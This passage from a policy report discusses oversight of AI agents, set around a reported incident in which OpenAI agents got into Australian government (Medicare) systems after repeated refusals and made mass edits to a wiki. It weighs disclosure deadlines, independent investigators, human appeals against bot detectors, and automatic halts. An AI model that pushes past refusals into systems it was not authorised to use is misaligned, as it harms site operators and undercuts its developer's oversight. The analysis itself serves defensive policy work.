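A 15-day limit would have made a modest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew by 12 August, so it would have had to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that period. It can even give a company a reason not to look. To address this, lawmakers could require developers to monitor agents that have internet access, and could treat a long failure to notice as a breach in itself.

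The EU's rule also sends the report to a regulator. The people whose system the agent entered most need to know, because they may have a vulnerability to fix. Developers can reasonably object that early reports will contain errors and that too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find. Sending the affected site a short first notice, with a fuller report later, would address most of that objection.

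OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure framework. The first reports under it covered six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This is an improvement, but rivals may look better simply because they publish less. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect which companies publish such cases more than whose agents cause the most trouble.

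Independent investigators also need to be able to check what a company reports. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the investigators only a few days on site. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, as it does for official air accident investigators.

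### An appeal to a person

The equivalent remedy for people blocked by a defensive agent is a way to reach someone who can overrule it. The refusal page could show a reference number and a contact. In the earlier example of a site with a million visits, the detector blocked 9,500 legitimate ones. If 1% of those led to an appeal and each appeal took five minutes, one employee could handle all 95 in about eight hours.

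Programs can write appeals too, and the site correctly blocked 45,000 unwanted visits. If each of those visits led to an appeal, the same employee would face 3,750 hours of work. The site would need to limit appeals, for example to one per customer account or phone number, which would again exclude some of the people least able to show they are genuine. Suppliers also worry that explaining a block would help scrapers avoid the next one, but the employee can review an appeal and admit the visitor without disclosing which traits the model weighed.

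European law already requires something like this in a related setting. Under the Digital Services Act, larger online platforms must let users complain when the platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts, and must not decide the complaint solely by automated means. The duty doesn't cover a visitor whom a bot detector blocks from a site. Extending it to every online shop would be excessive, but there is a good case for extending it to services for which people have no alternative, such as government websites or banks.

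### Automatic halts

An automatic halt, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, stops a system when some measure passes a preset limit, even if no one is watching. OpenAI could have limited the total number of times its agents wrote to any one outside website. During the surge, they made about 1,900 edits a day on DseWiki. A limit of 100 would have stopped them on the first day, without anyone having to judge what the messages meant.

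A limit on the number of requests would probably have missed the Medicare agent, which needed only a few successful ones, but a limit on repeated refusals might have stopped it. Agents could also spread their work across many sites and stay below each limit, as some scrapers do. So the developer has to count across all its agents, which is easier for the company that runs them than for the sites they visit.

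A defensive agent that halts must still handle the visitors who are waiting. It can admit everyone, which gives attackers a reason to trigger the halt, or refuse everyone, which is roughly what visitors experienced in the Cloudflare outage. Going back to the last working rules is usually better than either. This leaves the site exposed to whatever the newer rules were meant to stop, but only until someone reviews them.

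### Are people too slow to help?

The usual argument against human oversight, that these systems work too fast for it, is correct for individual decisions. A site with a million visits a day receives about 12 every second, too many for a person to judge. On the acquisitive side, reviewing a billion agent runs at ten seconds each would take one person more than 300 years.

Setting rules and limits takes people much less work than making each decision by hand. In the fourth hour of the shop example, the software makes 46,856 decisions. If an employee then resets the refusal rate to 10%, that single decision lets the shop recover within the hour. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers stopped the updates and chose which file to restore, without scoring any visitors by hand.

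Speed was not the main obstacle in the Medicare case either. The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, which was late Thursday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. An alert after the first few refusals could have reached OpenAI's staff during office hours, and the agent could have been paused until someone responded.

An employee who oversees the rules may approve a change without understanding what it will do, particularly if a model wrote it and most earlier changes were harmless. Waiting for approval can also give an attack time to do more damage. A site could let its software tighten the rules immediately within a range set by a person, with each change expiring after an hour unless someone renews it. The supplier could also try a new rule on a small share of traffic first and compare how many people complain or fail the check with and without it.

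Having a person approve individual actions still makes sense where decisions are few and hard to reverse. ASD recommends that people review and approve their agents' actions, especially when other users or outside services are involved. Approving every click would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, and someone who gets fifty requests a day will soon agree to all of them. An assistant that asked only before spending money, deleting something or changing another person's booking would have asked its user about the waiting list.

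### Australia's response

Albanese announced a taskforce on 24 September. His department leads it, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. He asked it to find out whether the government's processes can handle incidents caused by AI, and to consider law enforcement and new legislation. He also referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate.

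An offence may be hard to establish because hacking laws generally depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI's researchers had asked only for information about medicine spending. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar difficulty in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, when it had to decide which person, if any, had accessed Amazon's computers. If the agent cannot commit a crime and nobody at the company meant it to get in, criminal law may not apply. Rules about how developers supervise their agents would not depend on anyone's intent.

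OpenAI apologised on 28 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly. It promised stronger safeguards and help with the country's cyber defences. On 23 November, the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released the emails and text messages at a senator's request. They show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

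As of December, the government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Albanese has said that the incident will inform it. Australia's existing duty to notify people of data breaches did not require OpenAI to tell Services Australia anything. The duty covers personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach, and it falls on the organisation that held the data.
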